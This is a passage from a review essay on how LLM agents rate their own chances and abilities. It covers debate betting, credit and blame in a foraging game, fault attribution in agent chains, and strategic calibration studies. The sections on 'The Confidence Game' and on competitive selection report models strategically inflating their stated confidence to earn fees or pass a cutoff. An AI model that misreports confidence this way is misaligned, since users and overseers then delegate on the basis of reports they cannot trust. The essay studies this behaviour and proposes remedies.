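(The paper's own table gives an average opening bet of 72.92% across all four conditions, which must be a misprint, because these four figures average 62.6%. The 72.9% for debates between different models agrees with the results it lists for each model.)

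In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended the debate putting their own chance of winning above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, but two sensible debaters can both expect to win if they have different information. For example, each may know that its own speech is good but not have read the other's. The average over all debaters is a better test of overconfidence, because it should be 50% however much each one knows, just as a class's stated chances of finishing in the top half should average 50%. The models' average was 23 points too high before they had read anything from their opponents.

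The average should also have stayed at 50% throughout. Reading the other side's case should raise some debaters' chances and lower others', but the average rose by 10 points. When the researchers asked models to consider why their opponent might win, the average rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

Models seem to have given little weight to the competition from the start, like people rating their own cycling. In another version, the researchers told them they faced a highly skilled debater, although they were again debating a copy of themselves. The average opening bet was 63.9%, almost the same as against an equal.

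Telling models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% brought their average opening bet to 50.0%, but partly because high and low bets cancelled out. GPT-4o-mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. Gemini also averaged only 43% against a copy of itself when it wasn't told the odds, so not every model overrated itself.

People also overrate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' answers varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with 8 for models facing a different model.

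The bets had no real stakes, though the prompts encouraged models to think of them as dollars. The researchers also had trouble establishing who had won because their AI judges often disagreed. This makes it hard to say which models were the most overconfident, but it doesn't affect the group average.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later result is in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where agents reported their confidence while discussing a question. Their confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 when it was wrong. The agents with wrong answers started lower, so they had more room to rise, but they still finished near 90%. This supports the finding that discussion makes models more confident. It doesn't measure overplacement, because the agents rated an answer, not their chances of beating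 anyone.

### Credit for gains and blame for losses

Shares of responsibility, like chances of winning, have a fixed total. If two partners cause a result together, their shares should add up to 1.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used this in a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Two players each choose one of nine locations, and the pair forages at the midpoint between them. Locations further out offer a larger reward but a higher risk of capture by a predator, and the players share gains and losses equally. After each round, each player rates their own share of the credit or blame on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

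The researchers paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or fond of risk. On average, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit for gains than of the blame for losses. For agents the gap was 0.031, less than half as large. (The standardised effect sizes were almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.43, because the agents varied less.)

The rounds in which the two partners chose different locations show where the gap comes from:

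| | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who chose the safer location | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Partner who chose the riskier location | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |
| Total | 1.125 | 0.919 | 1.090 | 0.998 |

The totals are approximate because I added averages across players rather than the two answers from each round. They suggest that people claimed about 12% too much credit and left about 8% of the blame unclaimed, while agents claimed about 9% too much credit and accepted essentially all the blame. Agents therefore differed from people mainly in accepting more of the blame.

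However, I wouldn't make much of the agents' fairness. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds, and an agent that usually answers "half" will look fair whether or not it has considered who did what. The study also compared people with only one model, so other models might divide credit quite differently.

Agents can also seem to dodge blame when they don't. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) inserted a fault at one link in chains of agents that passed work along, and asked the agents where it had arisen. In chains divided among three companies, GPT agents located the fault correctly 13.4% of the time when it came from their own company and 44.3% when it came from another. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%.

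The gap depended on the agents' positions in the chain, although it looks like an attempt to protect the company. An agent at the link where the fault enters finds it in its incoming material, so it blames an earlier agent. Even when the whole chain belonged to one company, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending only on where the fault entered. After the researchers allowed for position, company made no difference.

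### Mistaken confidence and strategic confidence

A debater that bets 75% may believe it, or may have some reason to say it. Stated confidence can go wrong in two places:

stated confidence − actual success rate = (stated confidence − believed chance) + (believed chance − actual success rate)

The first bracket is the strategic part and the second is the mistaken part. Researchers can usually observe only their sum.

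In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ruled out mistaken self-assessment by telling a language model its true chance of success. The model then reported either high or low confidence to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The model earned a fee whenever she delegated, even if it failed the task. She learned the result only if she delegated, and could use it to decide whether to trust the model in a second round.

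The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. If half the tasks were of each kind, only 64% of the tasks on which it reported high confidence would be ones it was likely to complete, compared with 100% for an honest agent.

In Arghal and colleagues' two-round game, the user can check the agent's claim by delegating, but honest reporting still can't be a stable outcome. They prove this by supposing that the user believes every report is honest. She would then attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation.

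Reputation still had some effect. The model exaggerated 12 to 16 percentage points more often once the current fee mattered enough relative to the next one. It also exaggerated less than the theory predicts, claiming high confidence on 72% of the difficult tasks in situations where a fee-maximising agent would always do so. This was apparently because the model underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

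In a second experiment, the model answered real maths questions and estimated its chances of being right. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82.2% but was right 72.6% of the time, so it was overconfident by 9.6 points. In the game, it was overconfident by 19.2 points. If its direct answers were its real beliefs, about half of its overconfidence in the game was mistaken and half was strategic. That is a big assumption, since training may have taught the model to sound surer than the evidence justifies.

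The incentive reduced accuracy as well as increasing bias. When asked directly, the model was 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but in the game the difference was only 13.9 points. A user can't correct for the lost accuracy by subtracting a fixed amount from every report.

The user in these experiments was a mathematical rule, so we don't know how often real people would have delegated. The strategic inflation also isn't evidence of a self-enhancement motive, because the game paid the agent a fee for being chosen, and an agent with no opinion of itself could exaggerate to earn it.

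Competition between agents has a similar effect. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed for two places. The researchers fixed each agent's work and initial confidence, then asked it to state its confidence again under different rules. Stated confidence was 21.8 points higher than after a neutral request when selection depended on it, but only 7.0 points higher when the reports were also scored against the results.

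This is the closest thing to a test of whether agents rate themselves differently when their ratings can be checked. The result agrees with the essay experiments, in which students lowered the grades they gave themselves when they had to defend them. But the scoring rule penalised wrong reports as well as checking them, so we can't tell whether checking alone would have worked.

Even with the penalty for exaggerating, 52% of the eligible agents raised their stated confidence enough to pass the selection cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. If the penalty for overstating by 0.5 is 0.25 units, the penalty for overstating by 0.1 is only 0.01. An agent just below the cutoff therefore gains by exaggerating if being chosen is worth more than this small penalty.

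Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to deduct the value of being chosen from the agent's reward, so that it gains nothing from selection. In a separate test, agents could look up the expected reward for each report they might make. With ordinary scoring, 75% got past the cutoff by misreporting, compared with 2.1% and 0.8% under two versions of the remedy. Most of the inflation in that test therefore came from the incentive rather than an inability to judge the work.

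### Seeing one another's records

None of these experiments tested whether seeing one another's past results changes how agents rank themselves, and no such experiment seems to have been published. Prasad and Nguyen made bets visible to both debaters, which left the average opening bet almost unchanged, but these bets didn't show how the debaters had performed in the past. Margalit and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, which raised some models' scores from their peers and lowered others'. A model's name may suggest its reputation, but it doesn't show how the model has done on the task.

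*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) comes closer, with a simulated labour market in which agents with public reputations bid for work over many rounds. An agent might reason that it must be less competitive than its good reputation suggests because it has lost three bids in a row. The researchers scored how well agents reasoned about such gaps between reputation and results, and agents with higher scores for this and related skills tended to earn more. The researchers did not compare agents that could see their rivals' records with agents that couldn't.

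Researchers could test the effect of feedback directly by randomly assigning each agent to see its own record, its rivals' records, both or neither, then asking where it expects to rank. Moore and Healy's model predicts that on easy tasks, seeing only its own record would make an agent overestimate its rank more, and seeing its rivals' records as well would remove the error. The researchers would have to ask privately and make sure no task or fee depended on the answer, because otherwise the agents' answers would be bids for work instead of what they believe about their rank.
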